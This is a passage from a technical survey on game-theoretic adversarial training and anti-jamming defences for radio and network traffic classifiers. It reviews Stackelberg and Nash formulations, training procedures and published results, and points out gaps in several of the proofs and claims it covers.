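The attacker's problem drops out, leaving only a minimisation over $w$ and $b$. With a standard loss such as the logistic loss, this problem is convex, so an ordinary solver finds the best commitment. Neither simplification holds for a deep network.

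### What the existence theorem guarantees

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that for deep networks the image version of the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, and that the defender's equilibrium strategy solves the min-max problem. They assume that the loss is continuous, that the network's width and depth and the attack radius $\epsilon$ are fixed, and that every weight lies between $-E$ and $E$ for some fixed $E$. The attacker may use any rule that assigns each input a perturbation within the radius.

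For any given weights, a worst perturbation exists because the loss is continuous and the set of permitted perturbations is closed and bounded. The resulting worst-case loss varies continuously with the weights, so it reaches a minimum on the closed, bounded set of permitted weights. Without the bound on the weights, a minimum may not exist. If a network separates its training data perfectly, for example, the logistic loss can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow.

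The attacker's rule in this game depends only on the input, while the min-max formula lets the perturbation depend on the label too. The two agree if each input has only one possible label. This implicit assumption can fail in radio, because two different modulations can produce the same samples in heavy noise. The equivalence then requires an attacker that knows which modulation the transmitter used.

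Gao and colleagues call the equilibrium network the best defence, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss, among networks with the same structure, under the worst perturbation within a given radius. The theorem gives no upper limit on that loss, so the best network may still be a poor defence. It also does not cover networks with other structures or perturbations beyond that radius.

They make a stronger claim for the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label. They state that the equilibrium network for this loss also has the highest adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. But the last step of the proof treats the network with the lowest average margin loss as the one with the fewest errors, and a different network can have fewer.

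For example, suppose a classifier computes $wx+b$, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B otherwise. Two thirds of the inputs are at $x=1$ and belong to A, the other third are at $x=0$ and belong to B, and the attacker can shift $x$ by 0.1.

| | Average worst-case margin loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $w=1,\ b=1$ | −0.9 | 67% |
| $w=1,\ b=-0.5$ | −0.4 | 100% |

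The first classifier has the lowest possible average loss even though it assigns every input to A, because a few very large margins outweigh its errors. The existence theorem does not depend on this step and still holds.

Making a classifier more robust may also reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. Gao and colleagues proved that if the defender adds the clean loss to its objective, the new equilibrium has a worst-case loss at least as high as before and a clean loss at least as low. The trade-off was mild in their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They trained two networks adversarially, then retrained them on clean images while allowing the weights to change by at most 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.8% in one network and from 72.2% to 75.4% in the other, while adversarial accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points in both.

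The team also compared orders of play on a finite training set. If the defender commits first to a single network, its equilibrium loss is at least as high as when both sides choose at once and may randomise. The loss is the same or lower again if the attacker commits first. Committing first to a single network therefore gives the defender no advantage in this game, and choosing among networks at random can reduce its loss.

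*The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) reverses the roles, describing adversarial training as a game in which the attacker leads by crafting examples and the defender follows by updating the model. This order fits a network that trains on a stored set of perturbed signals, but the attacker cannot respond to the finished network, as was also the case in the experiments of Chivukula and colleagues.

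### The training loop

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *SafeAMC*, applied adversarial training to modulation classifiers. They did not describe it as a game, but they solved the same min-max problem. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled signals and give each one a starting perturbation, such as zero or a small random signal.
2. Hold the weights fixed and strengthen each perturbation with several steps of projected gradient descent.
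3. Compute the loss on the perturbed signals.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Continue with new batches over many passes through the data. Compute fresh perturbations each time, because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed.

One experiment used seven attack steps during training, each 0.36 times the permitted radius. Together the steps can cover about 2.5 radii, enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other. Each batch needs eight gradient computations instead of the usual one, seven for the attack and one for the weights.

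*SafeAMC* scales the perturbation limit with the signal's energy, but adds the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. To train for the radio version of the game, step 2 would also have to sample channels and noise, and pass the perturbation through $H_a$ before adding it.

The formula also counts only the original label as correct, which is a problem when a perturbation effectively changes the modulation. Maroto and colleagues found that a perturbation with 1% of the signal's power can turn 16-QAM into what is effectively 64-QAM, or the reverse, so even the best classifier can do no better than guess for these schemes. A defender would need a smaller perturbation limit for dense modulations than for simple ones, which they suggest for future work.

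### Why training can miss the equilibrium

Step 4 ignores the fact that the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applied to image classifiers. If $\delta^{*}$ is the only worst perturbation for an input, then

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,\delta)\Big]=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)\Big|_{\delta=\delta^{*}}.$$

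The defender can therefore find $\delta^{*}$, treat it as a constant and compute an ordinary gradient.

A seven-step search on a deep network usually only approximates $\delta^{*}$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem then does not strictly apply, but notes that adversarial training still works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor approximation can send the weight update in a misleading direction, and observes that practitioners generally stop the search early anyway.

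An exact search may not be enough either. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises a result by Latorre and colleagues for inputs that have several equally bad perturbations. Suppose an input has two, whose losses have gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ with respect to two weights. A small step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient reduces the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second by $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction $(-1,0)$ reduces both. The defender has to consider several worst perturbations together to find such a direction.

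The outer problem is also hard to solve because the worst-case loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may settle in a local minimum. The theorem of Gao and colleagues shows that the best weights exist but gives no way to find them. It also concerns the full distribution of inputs, whereas in practice the defender minimises the average loss over a finite training set.

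One of the radio results is consistent with this. Maroto and colleagues trained one network against perturbations at −20 dB relative to the signal and another against stronger ones at −15 dB. Under attack at −15 dB, the first network was slightly more accurate, at 28.6% compared with 28.1%. If training had found the exact equilibrium for the stronger attack, the second network should have done at least as well. However, the gap is small, and training does not directly optimise test accuracy.

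### Differentiating through the attacker's response

Some methods include the attacker's reaction in the gradient. If $\delta^{*}(\theta)$ is the attacker's response and $L_D$ the defender's loss, the full derivative is

$$\frac{dL_D}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta^{*}}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\delta}.$$

The second term measures how changing the weights affects the defender's loss by changing the attacker's response. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* that standard adversarial training omits this term. The omission does no harm in a zero-sum game if the attacker has found a unique worst perturbation, because small changes to the response then have no first-order effect on the loss (Danskin's theorem). The term matters when the attacker stops its search early or has a goal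 other than maximising the defender's loss.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, give an example of the second kind. In one dimension, the defender chooses $\alpha$ and the attacker then chooses $\beta$, with payoffs

$$u_D=-(7\alpha+\beta^2),\qquad u_A=-3(\beta-\alpha)^2.$$

The attacker's best response is $\beta=\alpha$. A defender who treats $\beta$ as fixed sees a payoff with a constant slope of −7 in $\alpha$, and so lowers $\alpha$ without limit. A defender who anticipates the response maximises $-(7\alpha+\alpha^2)$ and stops at $\alpha=-3.5$.

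There are two common ways to compute the extra term. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the implicit function theorem, which gives

$$\frac{d\delta^{*}}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2u_A}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2u_A}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

For a perturbation of 128 I/Q samples, the matrix to invert is only 256 × 256. But the formula assumes that the best response lies strictly inside the permitted set, and a radio attacker often gains by using its full power. In that case, the equations must also include the power limit.

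The alternative is unrolling, which treats the attacker's search as a chain of $T$ steps and differentiates through each of them. Naveiro and Ríos Insua compared two versions. The backward version stores every intermediate attack and then works back through them, so its memory use grows with $T$. The forward version updates the derivative as the search proceeds, without storing the intermediate attacks, but its running time also grows with the number of values in the attack. In their test, it rose linearly with that number, while the backward version's running time stayed roughly constant. Unrolling is unsuitable for attacks whose steps keep only the sign of the gradient, because such a step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and the extra term would vanish.

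Zuo and colleagues used unrolling for language models. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, their method scored 32.8 BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 31.6 for the best competing method and 30.3 for ordinary training. They deliberately kept the attacker weak and measured quality on unperturbed text, so their results show a benefit on such text but do not show whether the extra term makes a classifier more robust.

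### Attackers with goals of their own

An attacker that impersonates another device wants the classifier to assign it one particular label, and may not care about the defender's loss. Stackelberg prediction games cover this case by giving the follower, here the attacker, its own target.

In the version studied by Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, the leader chooses the weights $w$ of a linear predictor. For each data point $x_i$ with true value $y_i$, the follower wants the prediction $z_i$ and solves

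$$\min_{\hat{x}_i}\ (w\cdot\hat{x}_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\lVert\hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term is the cost of manipulation, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The best response produces the prediction

$$w\cdot\hat{x}_i=\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{\gamma}.$$

If $\lVert w\rVert_2^2=\gamma$, for example, the follower moves the prediction halfway to its target. Larger weights make manipulation more effective, so the leader has to balance fitting the data well against keeping the weights small.

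Two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. With squared losses for both players, however, exact methods exist. Researchers first turned the game into convex programs, which standard solvers can handle but which become slow with many features. In 2022 a change of variables produced a simpler form:

$$\min_{\lVert r\rVert_2=1}\ \Big\lVert \hat{L}r-\Big(y-\frac{z}{2}\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

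Here $r$ contains the rescaled weights and one number that encodes their size, the matrix $\hat{L}$ comes from the data and the follower's targets, and $y$ and $z$ collect the $y_i$ and $z_i$. The game is now a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere.

Wei and colleagues solve the problem by repeating three steps that each take little compute. They solve a linear system whose matrix never changes, scale the result to unit length, and update a variable that tracks the difference between the scaled and unscaled results. In their experiments, this method matched the accuracy of earlier solvers in much less time.

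The proof that the method always finds the global optimum has a gap, because it treats every stationary point on the sphere as optimal, and the point with the highest loss is also stationary. A user can check afterwards whether $\hat{L}^{\top}\hat{L}+\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalue, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the unit-length constraint. If it has none, the solution is globally optimal.

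These methods do not extend to deep networks, since they depend on a linear predictor and squared losses.

### A Stackelberg classifier for network traffic

In *Robust Network Flow Classification against Malicious Feature Manipulation*, Li, Liang and Tizghadam trained a classifier in an explicit Stackelberg game. Their data are traffic features, such as packet lengths and the times between packets, not radio waveforms. A network operator uses the classifier to assign each flow to one of four service levels, and the sender may alter the flow's features to get a better level.

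The classifier leads with a matrix of linear weights $A$, and each sender follows. A sender minimises the sum of its loss from the assigned scores, with weights $b$, and a quadratic cost of changing its features. In the setting used for the experiments, where every feature is equally costly to change, the best response is

$$\hat{x}_i=x_i-\frac{1}{2\gamma_g}Ab,$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the weight of the manipulation cost. The team substituted this into the classifier's loss and solved the resulting single-level problem numerically.

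The dataset had 377,526 flows from 12 types of application, and the team used 100 features. They balanced the four classes with synthetic examples, used four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing, and repeated the experiment 30 times with new splits. The error rates were:

| | Manipulated flows | Unmanipulated flows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.675 | 0.130 |
| Stackelberg classifier | 0.122 | 0.161 |

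Game training almost eliminated the damage from manipulation but lowered the classifier's performance on honest traffic by about three percentage points. The classifier did better on manipulated flows than on honest ones because it was trained as if every sender manipulates.

The attack was also simple. The response formula does not depend on the individual flow, so all senders shift their features by the same vector, and the classifier can learn to expect that shift. Li and colleagues varied the cost and goal parameters, but the attacker they describe always follows the model used in training. The experiment therefore shows that the defence works in the game it was built for, but does not test it against senders with a different cost function or a less predictable response.

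### Stackelberg training of radio classifiers

No published study appears to train a radio classifier's weights in an explicitly stated Stackelberg game. Most radio papers on adversarial training solve the same min-max problem, or an approximation to it, without calling it a game. *SafeAMC* and Sagduyu and Erpek's defence for LoRa device identification are examples.

Wireless security papers that use an explicit game usually use it to choose something other than model weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) is the closest in subject, but it analyses a Nash game over how the attacker and defender operate. In *Stackelberg Game-Driven Defense for ISAC Against Channel Attacks in Low-Altitude Networks* (2025), an attacker, a base station and a drone with a reflecting surface allocate resources in a system that combines sensing and communication.

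*6G Sensing Security* (2026) compares a leader–follower game with a Nash-type game in a system that identifies attackers and selects antenna beams. Average detection accuracy was 69.41% with the leader–follower game and 38.38% with the Nash-type game. These figures are for two ways of updating beliefs about who is attacking, so they are not evidence that Stackelberg training makes a neural network more robust.

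The nearest recent equivalent is a detector for quantum key distribution, which shares encryption keys through quantum signals. In *Adversarial Learning Game for Intrusion Detection in Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), the defender commits to the detector's parameters, a gradient-free search looks for the most damaging attack on them, and the defender updates the parameters against that attack. The defender sets the alarm threshold separately to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, such as 1%, so the detector can't gain robustness simply by raising the alarm more often.

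## Games between a spectrum user and a jammer that learns

A defender can also keep its network's weights fixed and use a game to choose how often to act against the network's output. This choice is a single number, so the game is much easier to solve than the one in adversarial training. Researchers have studied the simpler game between a transmitter that shares a channel with other users and an adversary that learns when the transmitter will send.

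### Misleading the jammer with deliberate errors

At the start of each time slot, the transmitter senses the channel, classifies it as busy or idle, and sends a packet if it is idle. If the receiver gets the packet, it returns a short acknowledgement. The jammer has no access to the transmitter's classifier, but it can measure the power on the channel and check whether an acknowledgement follows. It uses these measurements to train a surrogate model that predicts which slots will have a successful transmission, and it jams only those slots. This takes less energy than constant jamming and is harder to detect.

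The defence is in effect a poisoning attack that corrupts the labels in the training data for the jammer's surrogate model. In some slots the transmitter reverses its decision, either staying silent on a channel classified as idle or sending on one classified as busy. Because every reversal risks a lost packet or a wasted slot, the transmitter reverses the decisions that mislead the jammer most. Its classifier gives each slot a score between 0 and 1, and the transmitter picks slots with scores far from the decision threshold, where its behaviour would otherwise be easiest to predict.

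Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018), in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, simulated this defence without formulating a game. The transmitter's throughput was 0.766 packets per slot without a jammer and 0.050 with one that learned. The team also tried the defence against two simpler jammers. One reacts to the power it senses at that moment, and the other jams half of all slots at random. The transmitter's throughput was:

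| Decisions reversed | Jammer that learns | Sensing-based jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
| 10% | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
| 50% | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.192 |

When the transmitter reverses 20% of its decisions, its throughput against the learning jammer more than quadruples, but remains below a third of its level without jamming. Against the other two jammers, every additional error lowers throughput because they have no training process to corrupt. The defence therefore does not transfer even to simpler attackers with the same goal.

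Erpek and colleagues let the transmitter search for its error rate. It tries a rate for 500 slots, measures throughput from the acknowledgements, and moves towards the rates that do better. Without any information about which jammer it faced, the transmitter settled at 20% against the learning jammer and at zero against the other two. The search took about ten rounds, or 5,000 slots, and requires the jammer to keep the same method during that time.

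A later paper, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019), applied the same defence to a different attack. The adversary transmits during the short sensing period instead of jamming the data, so an idle channel looks busy and the transmitter stays silent. The transmitter's network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons and used the ten latest power measurements as input. It learned from 500 labelled samples and misclassified fewer than 1% of slots in testing. The adversary trained its own network on what it could measure from a different location.

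In a run of 500 slots, 96 were idle. Normalised throughput, the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots, was 98.96% without an attack and 3.13% with one, so only three packets got through. Jamming data transmissions with the same energy reduced throughput only to 41.67%, because the data period is nine times as long as the sensing period.

Deliberate errors raised throughput to 41.67% at an error rate of 20% and to 76.04% at 60%, but throughput fell to 56.25% at 80%. At the 60% error rate, only 73 of 404 transmissions (18.07%) succeeded. Since only 96 slots were idle, at least 308 of the transmissions were in slots that another user already occupied. If that user has priority in the band, these transmissions cause the interference that spectrum sensing is supposed to prevent.

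Sagduyu and colleagues recognised that the extra transmissions could disturb others and proposed having the receiver mislead the adversary instead. The receiver would sometimes withhold an acknowledgement for a packet it had received, or send one when no data had arrived. The transmitter would signal when to do this with a one-bit flag. They expected similar protection because the adversary would collect the same false labels, but they reported no separate results for this version.

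### A game over when to defend

Deliberate errors help a transmitter that is under attack but hurt it otherwise. Attacking takes effort, and the adversary gains less from it when the transmitter is defended. Sagduyu (2022) modelled this conflict as a Nash game in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification*.

In the simulation, a primary user sends a QPSK signal half of the time. A secondary transmitter uses a small convolutional network to classify 16 I/Q samples as "signal" or "no signal", at an SNR of 3 dB over a fading channel. The network had 1,000 samples, 800 of them for training, and reached an accuracy of 0.9755. When the channel is idle and nobody jams it, a packet arrives with probability 0.95.

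The adversary trains a surrogate with the same architecture on signals that reach it through its own fading channel, also at 3 dB. It jams when the surrogate predicts that a transmission will succeed. The jamming cut throughput from 0.4594 to 0.0532 packets per slot. The success ratio, or the share of transmissions that got through, fell from 0.8996 to 0.1091.

In the first version of the game, the transmitter either applies a fixed level of deliberate errors or none, and the adversary either attacks or does not. Let $u_{DA}$ be the transmitter's reward when it defends under attack, $u_{D0}$ when it defends and there is no attack, $u_{0A}$ when it is attacked without a defence, and $u_{00}$ when neither side acts. The reward is either throughput or the success ratio. If the transmitter defends with probability $p_D$ and the adversary attacks with probability $p_A$, their payoffs are

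$$U_D=p_D\big[p_Au_{DA}+(1-p_A)u_{D0}\big]+(1-p_D)\big[p_Au_{0A}+(1-p_A)u_{00}\big],$$

$$U_A=-U_D-c_A\,p_A.$$

The cost $c_A$ covers collecting data, training the surrogate and jamming. The earlier example of a transmitter and an attacker has the same structure.

Sagduyu found the Nash equilibrium with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. For each player $i$ there are two multipliers $\mu_{i,1},\mu_{i,2}\ge 0$ with

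$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial p_i}+\mu_{i,1}-\mu_{i,2}=0,\qquad \mu_{i,1}\,p_i=0,\qquad \mu_{i,2}\,(1-p_i)=0.$$

A multiplier can be positive only if the probability is at its limit of 0 or 1. Between the limits both are zero, so the derivative must be zero too and the player is indifferent between its two actions. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$p_A^*=\frac{u_{00}-u_{D0}}{u_{00}-u_{D0}+u_{DA}-u_{0A}},\qquad p_D^*=\frac{u_{00}-u_{0A}-c_A}{u_{00}-u_{0A}-u_{D0}+u_{DA}}.$$

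The outcome depends on the attack cost. With throughput as the reward, an attack cuts an undefended transmitter's reward from 0.4594 to 0.0532, a loss of 0.4062. If the attack cost is higher than this loss, the adversary does not attack and the transmitter needs no defence. If the cost is lower than $u_{D0}-u_{DA}$, the loss an attack causes to a defended transmitter, the adversary always attacks and the transmitter always defends. Both players randomise only when the cost lies between these two losses.

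### Reaching the equilibrium by repeated play

Neither side is likely to know the other's payoffs, which the formulas require. Fictitious play does not require them. In each round, a player calculates how often its opponent has used each action so far and chooses the best response to those frequencies. The transmitter defends if the adversary has attacked in more than a share $p_A^*$ of past rounds, and the adversary attacks if the transmitter has defended in less than a share $p_D^*$. Each player can calculate its threshold from its own payoffs.

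The transmitter infers from its reward whether it was attacked, and the adversary infers from the acknowledgements whether the transmitter defended. Sagduyu ran the procedure with an attack cost of 0.3 and an error rate of 40%, and notes that if both players' strategies converge, the result is a Nash equilibrium. The long-run frequencies of their actions do converge in this game, because fictitious play converges in every finite zero-sum game and this game is strategically equivalent to one, like that of Dritsoula and colleagues. The equivalence holds because the attack cost depends only on the adversary's action. The guarantee of convergence depends on both players observing past actions correctly. In practice, a packet lost to fading can look like an attack, and a missing acknowledgement does not prove that the transmitter defended.

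The payoffs are also simplified, because each reward under attack comes from a surrogate trained while the transmitter kept a constant error rate. A transmitter that turns its defence on and off gives the adversary a mixture of clean and corrupted labels, and the resulting surrogate might do better or worse than either of the two surrogates in the model. The adversary could also train during an undefended period and attack later. A game that tracks the surrogate's state between rounds would capture these effects, but it would be harder to solve.

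### Choosing the error rate directly

In the second version, the transmitter picks the share $d$ of decisions to reverse, from 0 to 1. Its reward is $u_A(d)$ under attack and $u_0(d)$ otherwise. In the simulations, $u_0(d)$ falls steadily as $d$ increases, while $u_A(d)$ rises at first, as the adversary loses track of the transmitter, and then falls, as the transmitter's own decisions become too unreliable.

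The adversary's cost now has two parts, a fixed amount $c_1$ for data and training, and $c_2\,r_J(d)$ for transmitting the jamming signal, where $r_J(d)$ is how often the surrogate recommends jamming. For values between the limits, the equilibrium satisfies

$$p_A\,u_A'(d)+(1-p_A)\,u_0'(d)=0,$$

$$u_0(d)-u_A(d)=c_1+c_2\,r_J(d).$$

Under the first condition, a slightly higher error rate would gain the transmitter as much under attack as it would lose without one. Under the second, the damage from an attack equals its cost. With $c_1=c_2=0.1$, the error rate is 0.33 if the reward is throughput and 0.42 if it is the success ratio. As the attack cost rises, both the error rate and the attack probability fall.

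These conditions identify an error rate that the transmitter cannot improve on with small changes. They do not prove that this rate is the best one, because the reward curves come from simulations and may have more than one peak. This version of the game also leaves out any equilibria in which the transmitter randomises among several error rates.

### What the gains and losses measure

Sagduyu compared the transmitter's reward at the equilibrium of the first game with four fixed combinations of actions. Averaged over the two reward measures, the differences were:

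| Fixed combination | Equilibrium reward compared with it |
|---|---|
| Attack, defence | 39% higher |
| Attack, no defence | 269% higher |
| No attack, defence | 12% lower |
| No attack, no defence | 57% lower |

The two losses are expected because the transmitter cannot choose a world without attacks. When both players randomise, the transmitter's two actions pay the same, so its equilibrium reward is

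$$U_D^*=p_A^*u_{DA}+(1-p_A^*)u_{D0}=p_A^*u_{0A}+(1-p_A^*)u_{00}.$$

This is an average of what the transmitter gets with and without an attack. If attacks do harm, the average must be higher than either reward under constant attack and lower than either reward without attacks. The structure of the game therefore determines the direction of all four differences, so the experiment shows only their sizes.

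The gains do not show that randomising beats a simpler defence either. The 39% improvement is measured between a case in which the adversary always attacks and one in which it attacks part of the time, so much of it comes from the adversary attacking less often. A fairer test would let the adversary respond to each rule the transmitter might adopt. If the transmitter always defended, for instance, the adversary might not find it worthwhile to attack at all.

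### If the adversary could see the commitment

If the transmitter in this Nash game could instead commit to a defence probability that the adversary observes, it would choose $p_D^*$ or slightly more, as in the earlier example, and the adversary would stay silent. The transmitter's reward would then be

$$p_D^*u_{D0}+(1-p_D^*)u_{00},$$

which is at least $u_{D0}$, the reward for defending in the absence of an attack. The 12% loss in the table would disappear. This holds only if attacking a defended transmitter does not pay. Otherwise no defence probability deters the adversary.

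The attack cost also changes over time. The adversary collects data and trains a surrogate mostly at the start. Once the surrogate exists, that effort has been spent whether or not the adversary attacks, so only the jamming cost can still deter it. The transmitter would then need to defend more often than the full attack cost suggests. It would also have to stop the adversary from gathering data in the meantime, although the adversary needs much the same observations to learn the transmitter's commitment.

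Three years before the Nash version, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, had described deliberate errors as a Stackelberg game. The transmitter leads by choosing the probability $p_d$ of reversing a high-confidence decision, and the adversary follows by choosing the settings $H$ of its neural network:

$$\max_{p_d}\ \min_H\ V(p_d,H),$$

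where $V$ is the transmitter's normalised throughput. Attacking is free here, so the transmitter cannot deter the adversary and can only make its predictions worse. High-confidence decisions are the more confident half for each label, so a $p_d$ of 20% means reversing about 10% of all decisions.

In the test, the adversary imitated a high-priority user during the sensing period, which made the transmitter back off for several slots. Throughput was 79.62% without the attack and 11.92% with it. The transmitter did not know how the adversary would train its network, so it searched for a good $p_d$ by trial and error, trying five values between 5% and 25% and then six more around the best one. It settled on 22%, which gave a throughput of 32.31%.

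The neighbouring values of 21% and 23% gave only 26.15% and 25.77%. Such jumps suggest that chance in the training or the traffic shifts the results by several points. If so, the best of eleven trials overstates what the transmitter would get by keeping that setting. The defence clearly helped, since even the worst trial reached 21.54%. But the search found a good response to one adversary's training procedure, which is a weaker result than the minimum over all settings that the formula requires.

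### A power-control game with an exact solution

Most explicit Stackelberg games against jammers involve no learned classifier. The players choose a transmit power, a channel or a beam direction. Jia and colleagues note that games over continuous quantities such as power can often be solved by convex optimisation, whereas games over discrete channels usually require learning by trial and error. In their own channel-selection game, the jammer leads and updates its channel slowly with one learning algorithm, while the users update theirs in every time slot with another. With four users transmitting at 15 W, the expected data rate was about 30% higher than if each user had picked channels at random.

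The power-control part of Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications*, shows what an exact solution looks like. A user transmits with power $P$ and a jammer with power $J$. Their channels to the receiver have gains $g$ and $h$, and the noise power is $N$. The quality of the link is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), here a plain ratio and not in decibels:

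$$\mathrm{SINR}=\frac{gP}{hJ+N}.$$

The user's payoff is $\mathrm{SINR}-c_SP$ and the jammer's is $-\mathrm{SINR}-c_JJ$, where $c_S$ and $c_J$ are the prices they put on power. The user leads.

The solution works backwards from the jammer's response. For a given $P$, the jammer's payoff is concave in $J$, so its maximum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{ghP}{(hJ+N)^2}=c_J,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad J^*=\sqrt{\frac{gP}{c_Jh}}-\frac{N}{h}.$$

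If this is negative, the jammer stays silent. Otherwise the user can put the response into its own payoff, which becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_Jg}{h}P}-c_SP.$$

The jammer's reaction has turned a benefit that grew in proportion to the user's power into one that grows only with its square root. Setting the derivative to zero gives the user's best commitment,

$$P^*=\frac{c_J\,g}{4c_S^2\,h}.$$

This is the solution as long as the jammer responds with positive power and neither player reaches its power limit.

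With $g=2$, $h=1$, $N=0.1$ and both prices at 0.5, the results are:

| | User's power | Jammer's power | SINR | User's payoff | Jammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves (Nash) | 4 | 3.9 | 2 | 0 | −3.95 |
| User leads (Stackelberg) | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.95 |

In the Nash game, each side responds to the other's power by raising its own until the user gains nothing from transmitting. A user that leads anticipates this and transmits at lower power, so the jammer uses less power too. Both are better off, as in the game about silences between packets that D'Oro and colleagues solved. But the link has half the SINR. The user benefits only by saving power, so a user that cared only about its data rate would not want this outcome.

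The commitment also depends on the jammer's channel and its price of power, neither of which the user can easily measure. Suppose the user thinks $h$ is 0.25 when it is 1. The user then transmits with a power of 4, the jammer responds with 3.9, and the user's payoff falls to zero, its value in the Nash game. A larger underestimate would make it negative. D'Oro and colleagues note that, in their own game, the leader does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium if it knows the jammer's payoff function and all its parameters, but loses this guarantee if its knowledge is imperfect.

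### Adding antennas and a reflecting surface

The full model of Tang and colleagues has many more variables. The user chooses its transmit power, the directions in which it sends and receives, and the settings of every element in a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small elements that reflect radio waves with an adjustable phase. In the active version, each element can also amplify the wave, which helps the user but adds noise and can strengthen the jamming signal.

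The simulated surface had 50 elements and was 200 metres above the ground, between a transmitter and a receiver about 400 metres apart. The transmitter and jammer each had four antennas, and the receiver had two. The user could use up to 5 W of power and the jammer up to 10 W.

The jammer's best response can still be calculated exactly. It points its beam to maximise the jamming power that reaches the receiver, then sets its power with a formula like the one above. The user's problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm improves the power, the beams and the surface in turn. It stops at a point that none of these steps can improve, but that point may not be the best commitment overall.

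With the active surface, the user's payoff was higher than with a passive surface or none, wherever the jammer was. The user did worse against a jammer that always used full power than against one that optimised its own payoff. The full-power jammer ignores the penalty for using power, which limits the jammer's response in the model. Tang and colleagues also interpret the results as confirming a first-mover advantage, but none of their comparisons changes the order of moves. Testing for that advantage would require a Nash version of the game with the same equipment.

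*Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, dropped the assumption that the user knows the jammer's channels. The user has only estimates with a known limit on their error, while the jammer knows everything. The robust strategy maximises the user's payoff for the worst channels within that limit. In simulations with a 20-element surface, it did better than a strategy that treated the estimates as exact, but worse than one with perfect knowledge.

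The jammer's payoff was also lower when the user trusted its estimates. Tang and colleagues explain that the user's mismatched commitment led the jammer to transmit at high power, which hurt the user and also lowered the jammer's payoff because of the power it used. The robust strategy protects against errors in two channels of a known model, but not against a jammer with another objective.

### Deceiving an eavesdropper

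A game with only a few possible responses can have an exact solution even when the follower interprets messages instead of setting a power level. In *Physical Layer Deception as a Stackelberg Game* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a transmitter encrypts a share $\alpha$ of its messages so that the encrypted text is a plausible but false message. It sends the key separately, or a dummy sequence when a message is not encrypted. An eavesdropper that receives the message but no valid key can believe it, discard it, or guess a different message.

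Suppose the eavesdropper fails to decode 80% of the real keys, and that its loss is 1 for acting on a false message and 0.5 for missing a message. Its average loss is $0.8\alpha$ if it believes every message without a valid key, and $0.5-0.1\alpha$ if it discards them all. If there are more than three possible messages, guessing is never better than discarding. The eavesdropper takes the option with the smaller loss, so the transmitter commits to the $\alpha$ at which the two losses are equal, which is 0.556. The eavesdropper's average loss is then 0.444 whichever option it takes.

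Suppose instead that each player responds to the other's latest move. If the eavesdropper believes every message, the transmitter encrypts everything, and the eavesdropper switches to discarding messages, with a loss of 0.4. The transmitter then does best to stop encrypting, so the eavesdropper believes everything again and its loss falls to zero. Chen and colleagues proved that such play alternates between two states and gives less security on average than the Stackelberg commitment. In simulations with fading, their design caused the eavesdropper 12% to 55% more distortion than a conventional scheme that relied only on lost packets.

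Fictitious play is less prone to this problem because it responds to the opponent's whole history of moves, not just the last one. A defender that retrains its classifier only on the latest attack could face the same problem, because the classifier may forget how to handle the previous attack.

### Leader and follower on the same side

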